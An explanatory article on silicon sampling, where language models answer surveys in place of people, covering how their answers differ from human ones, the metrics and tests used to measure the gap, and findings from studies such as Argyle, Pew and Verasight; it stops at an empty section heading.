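# When language models answer in place of people: how their answers differ from human ones, how the difference is measured and what causes it

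## What it means for a language model to stand in for a respondent

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Since about 2022, social scientists, pollsters and market researchers have used these models as substitutes for people they would otherwise interview. The researcher describes a person to the model, adds a survey question, and records the reply as if that person had given it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues named the practice silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2022). A set of answers collected this way, usually one per described person, is a silicon sample.

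Language models appeal to researchers as stand-ins for survey respondents because a model can complete a questionnaire in seconds for about a cent. Meanwhile, response rates to ordinary surveys have dropped over recent decades and the price of a completed interview has risen, as Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, found 75 preprints from January 2023 to mid-2026 that used models this way for substantive purposes. However, in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published in September, Smith (2026) of the Pew Research Center, a large American survey organisation, reported that synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

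### One respondent, from record to comparison

The study by Lam and colleagues closely follows the usual procedure. Interviewers for the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and morals, questioned 2,012 adults in Singapore. The researchers took 14 background facts from each person's record and inserted them into a fixed paragraph, called the persona, which addresses the model as "you". In an invented example, the model is told that it is a 43-year-old woman, a citizen born in Singapore, married with two children, who speaks Malay at home, finished secondary school and works as a clerk. The persona also includes class, religion and ethnicity. It leaves out the person's opinions because the model has to supply those.

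The full prompt begins with an introduction adapted from the interviewer's script, which says that the year is 2020, a researcher is visiting, "your" name was picked at random and the answers will stay confidential. The persona comes next, followed by an instruction to answer in character, a sample of the required format (a question code and a number) and the question with its options. One block of questions covers the effects of immigration on Singapore, such as whether it fills important job vacancies or increases crime, with 0 for disagree, 1 for hard to say and 2 for agree. Lam and colleagues call the prompt one-shot because it includes one sample of the expected output. But that sample shows only the format, and the prompt contains no human answers to the questions at hand. It is zero-shot if we count only the human answers it supplies, which are what matter for a stand-in. Adding a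 few real people's answers as examples would make it few-shot.

Lam and colleagues sent the prompts to the March 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 30 times for every person in the survey, which gave them 60,360 simulated respondents. In one version of the experiment, the model received each block of questions in a new session, so that its answers to earlier blocks could not affect later ones. In the other, it received the whole questionnaire at once. The first version was slower and cost about $604, twice as much as the second.

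On job vacancies, the real Singaporeans averaged 1.24 on the scale from 0 to 2, while the simulated ones averaged 2.00, which means that almost all of them agreed almost every time. On social conflict, the two averages were close, at 0.89 and 0.91. Over all 27 questions, the typical error was about 0.4 of a standard deviation of the human answers, which Lam and colleagues rate as moderately faithful. Simulated respondents gave the same answer as the real person behind their persona only about 40% of the time. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found similar near-unanimity on some questions among synthetic Americans.

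Firms work in much the same way. The polling company Verasight opens its prompt by telling the model to act as "a substitute for a human respondent". For its *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Verasight turned 1,500 interviews into 1,500 written personas, sent them to several models, and concluded that the models were not ready to replace human surveys. Verasight runs a panel of human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

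Researchers can take an answer from the model in several ways, called readouts. They can use a digit in the reply, the probabilities the model assigns to each option, a percentage it states outright, or free text that someone codes afterwards.

### Where the answer comes from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model reads text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words) and learns to predict each token from those before it. It can then assign a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but after "Can you eat", "bananas" is more likely than "home". A persona likewise changes the probabilities of what follows. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

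Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. They train it to imitate example answers. They also have people rate its replies, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so that its replies get high predicted ratings. The model's probabilities then reflect what raters liked as well as what people tend to write.

To produce an answer, software draws from the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature T, each option's probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a persona gives "agree" a probability of 0.7 and "disagree" 0.3. At temperature 1, about 70 of 100 draws will be "agree". At 0.7, a common setting in early work, about 77 will be, and at zero all 100 will be. Even at temperature 1, the 70/30 split may not match the split among real people who fit the description. It comes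 from drawing repeatedly on one persona, while disagreement in a real group comes from different people giving different answers.

### Shares, persons and effects

People want different things from a silicon sample, and a model can manage one while failing at another.

A pollster usually wants a question's marginal distribution, the fraction of the public that gives each answer. Argyle and colleagues write the distribution of votes as a sum over backgrounds, P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), where V is a vote and B a background. People who write on the internet are not representative of any electorate, so a model trained on their text has the wrong P(B) unless it is corrected. Silicon sampling replaces it with the distribution of backgrounds in a representative sample of real people. The accuracy of the result then depends on the model's estimate of P(V | B), how people of a given background vote.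 Mistakes about individuals may cancel in the total. In a population split evenly between yes and no, a model could get every person's answer wrong and still report the correct shares.

Errors cannot cancel out in this way when a model predicts one person's answer. Ku and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on a 2024 Taiwanese election survey. They gave models a respondent's basic demographics and answers to 28 questions, then asked for that respondent's answers to 14 others. The best model gave the exact answer 52% of the time. Guessing the most common answer for everybody was right 47% of the time, and a random forest, a conventional statistical method, was right 58% of the time after training on about 960 people from the same survey. The models had a slight advantage in this comparison because the prompt also included how the population as a whole had answered. Research on digital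 twins, which are personas built from one real person's earlier answers or interview, also tries to predict individual answers, but with more detailed information about each person.

A firm considering a price rise cares about an effect, which is the difference that changing a question or an option makes. If the model overstates agreement by ten points under both wordings, subtracting one result from the other removes the error, but an error that varies with the wording remains. The record on experiments is quite good. According to Ku and colleagues, Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 in 2024 to simulate 70 preregistered experiments and obtained an adjusted correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real effects. That is an impressive ranking of the effects, but the correlation doesn't measure whether their sizes were right, since doubling every simulated effect would leave it unchanged.

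In *Frontiers in Making up People*, a sceptical blog post written for a graduate seminar on forecasting, Recht (2026) concedes the point about prediction, citing new work by Eva Vivalt on forecasting randomised trials. Recht's main objection is about measurement. An election forecast can eventually be checked against the vote count, but an estimate of the share of the public that approves of immigration can only be checked against another survey, which has sampling problems of its own. The human figures that researchers compare with a silicon sample therefore contain some error too, though hardly enough to explain the difference between 2.00 and 1.24.

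### GPT-3 and the first experiments

In September 2022, Argyle and colleagues posted a paper on GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. The journal *Political Analysis* published it the following year. They proposed that a model trained on so many writers contains many biases, rather than the one uniform fault critics usually described, and that the right description of a person can elicit the matching bias. Their central term, algorithmic fidelity, is the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human subgroups.

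"Out of One, Many" proposes four criteria for judging whether a language model can stand in for a respondent. Readers should be unable to tell the model's text from human text. The answer should let them infer the background of the person the model was asked to represent. It should also follow naturally from the description of that person. Finally, the links between attitudes, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data. The paper sets no numerical threshold for these criteria, so later researchers could disagree about whether similar results show that the method works.

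The best-known test used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. For each respondent, the researchers wrote a short first-person backstory with up to ten facts, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party. The backstory ended with a phrase such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded the probabilities the model gave to the Republican and the Democrat as the next word. If the Republican's probability was above one half, they counted the answer as a Republican vote.

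| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Same vote as the real person | Same vote, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

Argyle and colleagues read these figures as strong support, and noted that GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, before the last of the three elections. But the vote shares were least accurate in 2020, even though person-by-person agreement was highest that year. The silicon electorate put Biden about 6 points ahead, while the surveyed one put him about 18 ahead. Much of the person-by-person agreement was also easy to achieve, because a backstory that states "strong Republican" makes the vote easy to guess. The match was 97% among strong partisans but not far from chance among people with no party leaning. The paper responds that political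 scientists also find these voters hard to predict.

In another study, GPT-3 was given backstories and listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Paid evaluators, 2,873 in all, thought people had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the human lists, but they correctly guessed the writer's party slightly less often from GPT-3's lists. In the last study, GPT-3 was given eleven of a respondent's answers and supplied a twelfth. The associations between pairs of items were close in strength to those in the survey. The paper expressly does not claim to simulate a particular individual.

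Other researchers had the idea of using language models in place of human participants at about the same time. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, reran classic experiments with simulated participants, changing little more than each participant's surname and title. In economics, John Horton of MIT (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, proposed "homo silicus" as a counterpart to homo economicus, the idealised rational agent of economic theory. Researchers can give homo silicus money, information and preferences, put it in a situation and see what it does.

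Horton ran four experiments on GPT-3 models for about $50. In one, taken from a 2002 study, a player divides money with a stranger. In one round, the player gets 400 either way and decides whether the stranger gets 400 or 750. About 31% of the human subjects chose 400. The most capable GPT-3 model followed instructions to care only about fairness or only about its own payoff. Without either instruction, it chose the larger total. Weaker models mostly made the same choice whatever the instruction. In the other experiments, the most capable model favoured whichever budget split the prompt presented as the status quo, as people do. It also judged steep price rises after a snowstorm unfair, and hired dishwashers with more experience when a minimum wage applied.

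Horton argues in that paper that a model resembles a random number generator more than an average, so its answers should spread out as people's do. Yet in the money games, the model's choices lacked the spread seen among real players unless Horton gave it different personas. Horton saw the method as a cheap way to pilot studies that would still need human subjects. In a February 2026 revision, Horton, Filippas and Manning, who have a financial interest in a company that makes software for such simulations, call the original GPT-3 models woefully out of date. They reran the money games on models mostly from 2024 and found that, without personas, these also chose quite differently from people, and differently from one another.

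### Behavioural misalignment

Behavioural misalignment is a systematic difference between the answers a model gives in the role of a respondent and the answers or choices of the people it represents. "Systematic" means that the difference is not due to chance. With 2,012 people, chance moves the Singaporean average on job vacancies by about 0.02, but the gap was 0.76, so rerunning the prompts will not close it.

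The opinions a model gives by default, without an assigned persona, are a separate subject. GPT-3 preferred the larger total in Horton's game by default, but not when prompted to be selfish. How lopsided a model's defaults are doesn't determine how well it can answer as other people.

The word "misalignment" also has an older use in AI safety, for a system that pursues goals its developers or users do not want. A model can answer differently from the people it stands in for without doing that. Lam and colleagues asked how justifiable it is to claim benefits one has no right to, from 1 for never to 10 for always. Real Singaporeans averaged 2.51, because some of them think it can be justified, while GPT-5.4 averaged 1.00. Most people would be content with an assistant that condemns benefit fraud every time, but when the model stands in for the Singaporean public, its answers leave out everyone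 who disagrees. The model was more permissive than Singaporeans on divorce, though, averaging 6.02 in the slow version against their 4.14.

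## How the difference from human answers is measured

The simulated Singaporeans' average answer was far from the real one on job vacancies and close to it on social conflict. But a model can match the human average and still be wrong about how many people hold each opinion, which people hold it and what would change their minds. Researchers therefore compare simulated samples with human ones at several levels. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, call the validity of simulated respondents "claim-dependent", meaning that success at one level does not justify a claim about a harder one.

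### From the mean to the effect

Suppose people answer a question on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and 20% of them choose each option. A model answering as the same people chooses 3 in 80% of cases, and 2 and 4 in 10% each. The mean is 3 for both. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 2 for the people and 0.2 for the model. Comparing only the means would show no difference, even though the people are divided and the model's answers are mostly neutral.

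The numbers in this example are invented, but real data show the same pattern. In the Singaporean data, Lam and colleagues found that the simulated answers varied less than the human ones on all 27 questions. Their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) was on average 24% of the human figure, compared with 32% in the invented example.

Matching the marginal distribution is a stricter test than matching the mean or variance, because the distribution determines both. But a model can match it and still get each group's answers wrong. If 80% of older people and 20% of younger people favour a policy, and the groups are equally large, a model that reports 50% for each group gets the overall figure right but is off by 30 points for both groups. Correct subgroup figures add up to a correct total, as long as the groups are weighted correctly.

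Individual answers are harder again to match, and the best guess about each person can misrepresent the group. Among the older people, 80% say yes. A model that answers yes for a random 80% of them has the right distribution but agrees with the real person only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that answers yes for all of them agrees 80% of the time but leaves out the view of the 20% who say no. The November 2026 revision of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study that simulated 1,052 Americans, makes the same point. On questions from the long-running General Social Survey, giving everybody the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time but removed all variety.

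The joint distribution covers combinations of answers. If it is correct, the marginals (the distributions of answers to each question alone) are correct too, but correct marginals don't guarantee a correct joint distribution. Suppose a survey asks people whether they support each of two policies, and half support both while the other half support neither. A model answers yes half the time on each question, but answers the two independently, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of its sample. The marginals are correct, but half of the simulated respondents support exactly one policy, which no real person does. A political party using this sample to estimate how many voters support both policies would get 25% when the true figure is 50%.

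Estimated effects are not always the hardest results to get right, because errors that are equal under both versions of a question cancel. Whether a simulation is accurate enough depends largely on whether the researcher needs the direction of the effect, its size, or its size within a subgroup. Travel researchers, for instance, need sizes to estimate the value of travel time, which is how much people would pay to save an hour. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both people and simulations. The simulations with the most information about each person produced effects that correlated at 0.92 with the human ones, but the median effect was 4.9 times too large. Those results would help a researcher choose the most promising of the five treatments, but a researcher who used them to decide how many participants to recruit would recruit too few.

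Hung and colleagues measured the difference at several levels within the same studies. They reran six published conjoint studies, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, with five models, mostly from 2024. Every model passed their test on the marginal shares of features among the chosen options, but none passed on individual choices. The individual test is more informative because the marginal test was very easy. The marginal test allowed a Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions, of up to 0.3, so a model could pass with an 87/13 split where people split 50/50. Also, because the experimenter randomises the features, even a model that chose at random would get shares close to the human ones.

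### Distances between two distributions

The gap on a single question with K options can be measured by comparing pₖ, the share of people who choose option k, with qₖ, the model's share for that option.

The mean absolute error is the average gap per option, (1/K) Σ |pₖ − qₖ|. In the five-point example the gaps are 20, 10, 60, 10 and 20 points, so the error is 24 points. The figure is easy to read, but it depends on the number of options. Adding three options that neither people nor the model chose would lower the error to 15 points without changing any answers.

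Total variation distance avoids this by taking half the sum, ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the smallest share of answers that would have to change to make the distributions identical. It is 0.6 in the five-point example. For the pair of yes/no questions, it is 0 for each question alone but 0.5 for the four combinations of answers, because the share giving each combination differs by 0.25.

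Total variation can mislead on ordered scales, because it treats all options as equally far apart. It is 0.1 whether a model shifts 10% of all answers from "agree" to "strongly agree" or from "agree" to "strongly disagree".

A bare distance also depends on how hard the question is. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets into one benchmark and scored models against a uniform guess U, which gives every option the same share:

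S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

Here P is the human distribution and Q the model's. A perfect match scores 100 and the uniform guess scores 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored highest of 45 models, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. The formula divides by zero when human answers are spread evenly, as in the five-point example, so Hu and colleagues instead divide by the average over all questions in the dataset. On questions where most people agree, the uniform guess is so poor that a flawed model can score well. If 90% of people say yes and the model always says yes, it scores 75 by the formula above, even though it never gives the minority's answer.

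Jensen–Shannon divergence comes from information theory. Its starting point is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/qₖ), which measures how badly Q serves as a description of P. That quantity changes if P and Q swap places, and it is infinite whenever people choose an option that the model never chooses. Both ends of the five-point scale are such options. The Jensen–Shannon version compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

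JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between 0 and 1, and in the example it is 0.36. Many researchers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.60 for the same data, so readers may mistakenly compare one paper's divergence with another's distance. The unit has no everyday meaning, and the divergence, like total variation, does not depend on the order of the options.

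Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, takes the order of the options into account. On a scale with equal steps it is the sum of the gaps between cumulative shares, Σ |Fₖ − Gₖ|, where Fₖ is the share of people who chose option k or lower and Gₖ is the same share for the model's answers. In the example, the cumulative shares at options 1 to 4 are 20, 40, 60 and 80% for the people and 0, 10, 90 and 100% for the model. The gaps are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so the distance is 1.0. This means the simulated answers would have to move an average of one step along the scale to reproduce the human distribution.

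For the model that moves 10% of the answers from "agree", this measure gives 0.1 if they move to "strongly agree" and 0.3 if they move to "strongly disagree". It works well for agreement scales but not for questions about religion or party, where the result would depend on the arbitrary order of the options. A distance of 1.0 is also a much bigger error on a five-point scale than on a ten-point one.

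### Scoring individual answers

For numerical answers, researchers often turn the absolute error for each person into an accuracy score, 1 − |y − ŷ| / range, where y is the person's answer, ŷ is the model's, and the range is the length of the scale. Even answers that use no information about the people can get a high average score. On the five-point question above, random answers would score 0.60, and answering 3 every time would score 0.70.

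Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran into this lower limit in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which compared people with their digital twins on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only, with no persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
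| Answers to over 500 earlier questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of a person's own answers to the demographic facts barely improved the digital twins' accuracy. It noticeably improved their correlation with the human answers, though 0.197 is still low. Peng and colleagues explain the discrepancy with an example in which two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are off by one point each, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. A study of individuals needs both measures, because accuracy reflects how far the twins' answers are from the human ones and correlation reflects whether they preserve the order.

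The correlation also depends on whether it is calculated across people or across questions. Peng and colleagues calculated it across people, for one question at a time. Earlier work on interview-based twins calculated it across questions, for one person at a time, which gave much higher figures. A model can score well on the second measure just by giving the typical answer to each question, because nearly everyone approves of some things and disapproves of others.

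People don't repeat their own answers perfectly either, and many researchers adjust for this by dividing the model's accuracy by the rate at which people agree with themselves when they answer again, usually two weeks later:

normalised accuracy = model accuracy / human test–retest agreement

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) introduced the dataset of 2,058 Americans on which those twins are based. The twins' accuracy was 71.72%, about 88% of the 81.72% that people scored for agreement with their own answers. Random guessing scored 59.17%, which is 72% of the human figure. The twins covered about 56% of the distance from random guessing to human consistency.

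Park and colleagues' figures for the General Social Survey show how much a score depends on the baseline. In the last column, a score of 0 matches the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, and 100 matches the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again.

| Method | Accuracy | Divided by retest | From most common answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
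| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A demographic persona that is "76% as accurate as people are about themselves" is barely more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. The rich personas still do impressively well on either scale. Some of the researchers founded or own part of a company that develops such simulations, but they themselves report the baselines used for this correction.

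A model can also exceed retest agreement, which is therefore not a true ceiling. Someone who would say yes on 80% of occasions agrees with their own earlier answer 68% of the time, while a model that always predicts yes for that person is right 80% of the time. A longer gap between test and retest would lower retest agreement, the denominator, and so raise the model's ratio. Park and colleagues found that on 108 of 131 questions, people were more consistent over two weeks than published reliability estimates from interviews two years apart would suggest.

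### Testing whether the difference is chance

With all of these numbers, a researcher still has to decide how large a difference is too large. Hong, Caldas and Liu (June 2025) argue in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* that any such cut-off is subjective. Their framework instead tests whether chance could explain the difference.

For one question and one subgroup, they collect n₁ human answers and n₂ answers from a model with an instruction such as to answer as if from the Northeast. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution. They then calculate cⱼ, the share of all the answers, human and simulated together, that fall on option j. If the null hypothesis is true, about n₁cⱼ people and n₂cⱼ simulated respondents should choose that option. With Zⱼ and Z′ⱼ for the actual counts, the test statistic adds up the departures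 from those expectations:

T = Σⱼ [ (Zⱼ − n₁cⱼ)² / (n₁cⱼ) + (Z′ⱼ − n₂cⱼ)² / (n₂cⱼ) ]

A permutation test estimates how large the test statistic T gets by chance. It pools all the answers, divides them at random into groups of the original sizes, and recalculates T, repeating this many times. The p-value is the proportion of these random divisions that give a larger T than the original groups, and the null hypothesis is rejected if the p-value is below 0.05.

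With 100 people and 100 simulated respondents who answer as in the five-point example, T is about 83, while it averages about 4 when the data are shuffled. The test therefore clearly rejects the hypothesis that the two groups have the same distribution of answers.

As a check, Hong and colleagues also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the cumulative shares. They summarised the rejections as S, the proportion of questions on which the model fails for a given subgroup, and Q, the proportion of subgroups for which it fails on a given question.

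Hong and colleagues applied the framework to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, on 498 questions that divide Americans, using data from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew surveys. With the shuffling test, S was at least 0.75 in every subgroup by race, age, income, region and so on. It was relatively high for people over 65, widowed people and those who attend religious services often. Q rose with the amount of human disagreement, from around 0.35 on the least divided questions to about 1 on the most divided, where the model failed for nearly every subgroup. With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, Q rose similarly, from about 0.2 to 1. They suggest that the prompts may not have steered the model enough, or that safeguards may have kept it from taking positions on controversial topics, but their test can't separate these explanations.

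The test's results also depend on the sample size. With ten answers on each side in the same proportions as the five-point example, about 7% of shuffles produce a T at least as large as the real one, so the test would not reject this badly distorted model. With 10,000 answers on each side, it would reject a model that says yes 52% of the time when people say yes 50% of the time. A failure to reject therefore isn't evidence that two distributions match, as Hung and colleagues warn about their own tests. S is also an imperfect way to rank subgroups, because a group with more human respondents will produce more rejections for the same gap. For these reasons, a p-value needs to be reported together with a distance.

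In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) use sample size to measure the difference between simulated and human answers. Simulated answers cost almost nothing, so a researcher can collect thousands and get a tiny margin of error around the wrong figure. In their illustration, where 40% of people say yes but the model's rate is 60%, the confidence interval stops containing the human rate at around 18 simulated answers.

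One method takes questions with known human results and finds the largest number of simulated answers at which confidence intervals built from them still contain the human figure about as often as they should. After a correction for extra width built into the intervals, this gives the number of real respondents who would be as informative as the model. On OpinionQA, the best of eight models was GPT-4o, from 2024, which was equivalent to about 58 people. A poll of that size has a margin of error of about 13 points on an evenly divided question. On school mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, all eight were equivalent to about 20 people or fewer. An equivalent number of respondents is more useful to a client than a Jensen–Shannon distance, but calculating it requires human data on similar questions.

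### What a fair comparison needs

Human data contain noise, so a distance of zero is not a realistic target. If a population's answers are spread evenly over five options, two random samples of 100 people will differ by about 0.11 in total variation on average, and two samples of 1,000 by about 0.04. The noise is worst for small subgroups. Hu and colleagues tested groups with a single shared trait, such as an age range, because adding a second trait would have left too few people for a reliable human distribution.

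The most direct way to account for noise in human answers is to measure how closely a second human sample matches the first. If there is only one sample, researchers can split it in half. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) does this 1,000 times and correlates the halves across questions. On the average answer to each question, the halves correlated at 0.98, while a zero-shot model reached 0.71, so human noise accounts for little of the model's shortfall. On differences between ideological groups, the halves correlated at only 0.35, lower than the 0.47 between a half-sample and a model further trained on 2024 survey data.

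That is possible because a prediction has no sampling noise of its own. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* therefore uses the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), to estimate the reliability of the full sample from the correlation r between halves. The square root of that reliability is roughly the correlation that a perfect prediction would reach. For r = 0.35, the reliability is 0.52 and a perfect prediction would reach about 0.72, so even the better model had room to improve.

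A fair test also needs simple methods for comparison, which depend on the level at which answers are compared. For individual answers, they include the most common answer, a prompt with no persona, and a conventional statistical model. In the study by Park and colleagues, boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of if-then rules, reached 72.6% on the General Social Survey, against 72.8% for the language model with the richest prompts. Unlike the language model, the trees had learned from other participants' answers to the questions they were predicting. This gave them an advantage, but anyone with local data would have it too.

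For whole sets of answers, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) used generators fitted to the human data. The simplest draws each answer separately from that question's human distribution, like the model in the yes/no example. A Gaussian copula adds the correlations between pairs of questions, and a latent class model assumes that the population consists of a few types of people. Kumagae and Kaneko also checked their measure, the respondent coverage gap (how far real people are from the nearest simulated one), on a second human sample, which scored 1.00, as it should.

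Generators with a known flaw are also useful for testing the measures. On American data from the World Values Survey, per-question Jensen–Shannon distances were between 0.08 and 0.11 for all the generators that matched how often people gave each answer, whether or not they linked a respondent's answers to one another. On a published score for correlations between questions, a generator that draws every answer independently within each demographic group scored 0.994, almost the same as the 0.995 for two halves of the human sample. The score compares how answers vary together from group to group, so separately shuffling each question's answers among the members of a group leaves it unchanged.

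## Opinion surveys: errors in overall results and in subgroups

Most of the evidence on how well silicon samples reproduce public opinion comes from repeating polls with simulated respondents. Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center did this with digital twins for a report published on 30 September 2026. They found that the twins gave poor overall estimates, were nearly unanimous on some questions and produced large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, and the results changed with the AI model. The researchers separately tested "timely and topical" questions, where a model is less likely to have read earlier polls.

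Pew has a stake in this question because it runs its own panel of randomly selected people and has promised not to use AI to create or model public opinion (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center Is – and Is Not – Using AI in Our Work*). However, other researchers, including a polling firm that tried hard to make the method work, have found the same kinds of errors.

### Results for the whole public

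The first widely cited warning, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee et al., 2024), tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the now outdated model behind the early ChatGPT. It compared the model's answers with the American National Election Studies from 2016 to 2020. The average scores were close to the human ones, but the simulated answers varied too little, and many regression coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data. These coefficients estimate relationships between variables, such as how much support for a policy changes with age among people of the same party and income. The same prompt also gave significantly different results over a three-month period, so a researcher using the model to track opinion could have mistaken a software update for a change in the public's views.

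The polling firm Verasight has published the longest series of tests on newer models. In the first, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (August 2025), Morris compared 1,500 simulated answers with 1,500 real ones. Depending on the model, the average error was between 4 and 23 percentage points on approval of President Trump and the "generic ballot", which asks which party's candidate people would support for Congress. According to FlowingData's *Real Polling Asks Real People, Unlike Synthetic Sampling* (2025), even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump. It also almost never answered "don't know", though about 3% of people did.

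In that study, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, was the most accurate of the first five OpenAI models, and Verasight found that the newer o3 and GPT-5 did worse. For *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Verasight had GPT-5 reason step by step and added information about voter turnout and an "attitudinal anchor" to the personas. These changes did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. One estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 points.

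In a later test, reported in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff invited other pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, then asked 2,000 American adults and a matching synthetic sample to answer them. The synthetic sample failed to reproduce the human answers on both political and non-political questions. The failure on non-political questions matters for firms that sell the method, because many of their customers want to know about products.

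After three largely discouraging studies, Verasight tried to build the strongest synthetic poll it could. In *Can AI "Digital Twins" Replace Human Respondents?*, the synthetic estimate of Trump's approval was about 2 points from the human figure, as close as many real polls are to one another. But errors on other questions reached 12.8 points, so a client who saw only the approval figure would be far too confident in the other results.

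### Groups within the public

In the same study, the average error was 6.6 points for the whole sample but between 10.4 and 13.8 points within party groups. Errors in opposite directions can produce this pattern because they cancel when the groups are combined.

Estimates for small groups can also be badly wrong without much effect on the overall result. In Verasight's first study, the average error in the main demographic groups was about 8 points, but the error on disapproval of Trump was as large as 15 points for Black respondents, and FlowingData reports an error of 30 points for one smaller group. If a group makes up an eighth of the sample, a 15-point error for that group moves the overall result by less than 2 points. An accurate overall result is therefore weak evidence that a silicon sample represents minorities well. This is a serious limitation because researchers often hope to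 use simulated respondents for the groups that are expensive to reach.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) reports the most damaging result on groups, which is that models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. The study compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values, and the groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

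An example shows how low that bar is. Suppose 60% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates support a policy, and the groups are equally large. The overall average is 55%, so using it for both groups gives an error of 5 points each time. A model has to come closer than that for its persona to be informative about the effect of education. The baseline does use the human survey's average, which someone relying entirely on simulated respondents would not have. But on this evidence, anyone who already has a national survey would estimate subgroup opinion more accurately by using the national average for each group than by using a model.

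Ratto also found larger errors for disadvantaged groups, meaning people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities. This fits Pew's result for Black adults but doesn't explain the result for Republicans, who are not disadvantaged in this sense, so there is probably more than one cause.

Researchers disagree about whether models exaggerate or understate differences between groups. Pew found that models exaggerate them. *Necessary for What?* (2026), which varied whose profile a model received and how many facts it contained, found that models make groups look more alike than they are. The models kept differences in people's circumstances but shrank or reversed differences in their attitudes, most strongly for religion and ethnic origin. Ratto found that models understated differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. In that study, the models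 erased group differences in some reports of people's circumstances, such as their access to services, which is nearly the opposite of what *Necessary for What?* found.

Part of the disagreement could come from a single fault, the near-unanimity that Pew observed. Suppose 55% of men and 45% of women support a policy, and a model always gives the most common answer for a persona's sex. All the simulated men say yes and all the simulated women say no, so a 10-point gap becomes a 100-point gap. If 80% of men and 60% of women support another policy, every simulated respondent says yes and the 20-point gap disappears. Near-unanimity therefore exaggerates a difference when the groups fall on opposite sides of 50% and hides it when they fall on the same side. Real models are less extreme than this, and near-unanimity can't explain reversed differences, which require the model to be wrong about what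 a group thinks.

Some differences may also arise simply because the prompt mentions the group. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested this with counterfactual swaps, changing one demographic fact in a persona to see whether the answers changed. The models' answers changed with every demographic field they received, which produced group effects that the human data did not support. A person's region or marital status may have nothing to do with their view of a new tax, but including it in the prompt may still change the model's answer.

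Neither kind of error is easy to correct afterwards. Ratto found that models rarely reproduced which groups differ most, and that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. A researcher therefore can't just halve the differences between groups, as would be possible if models always doubled them.

### A survey with surprising answers

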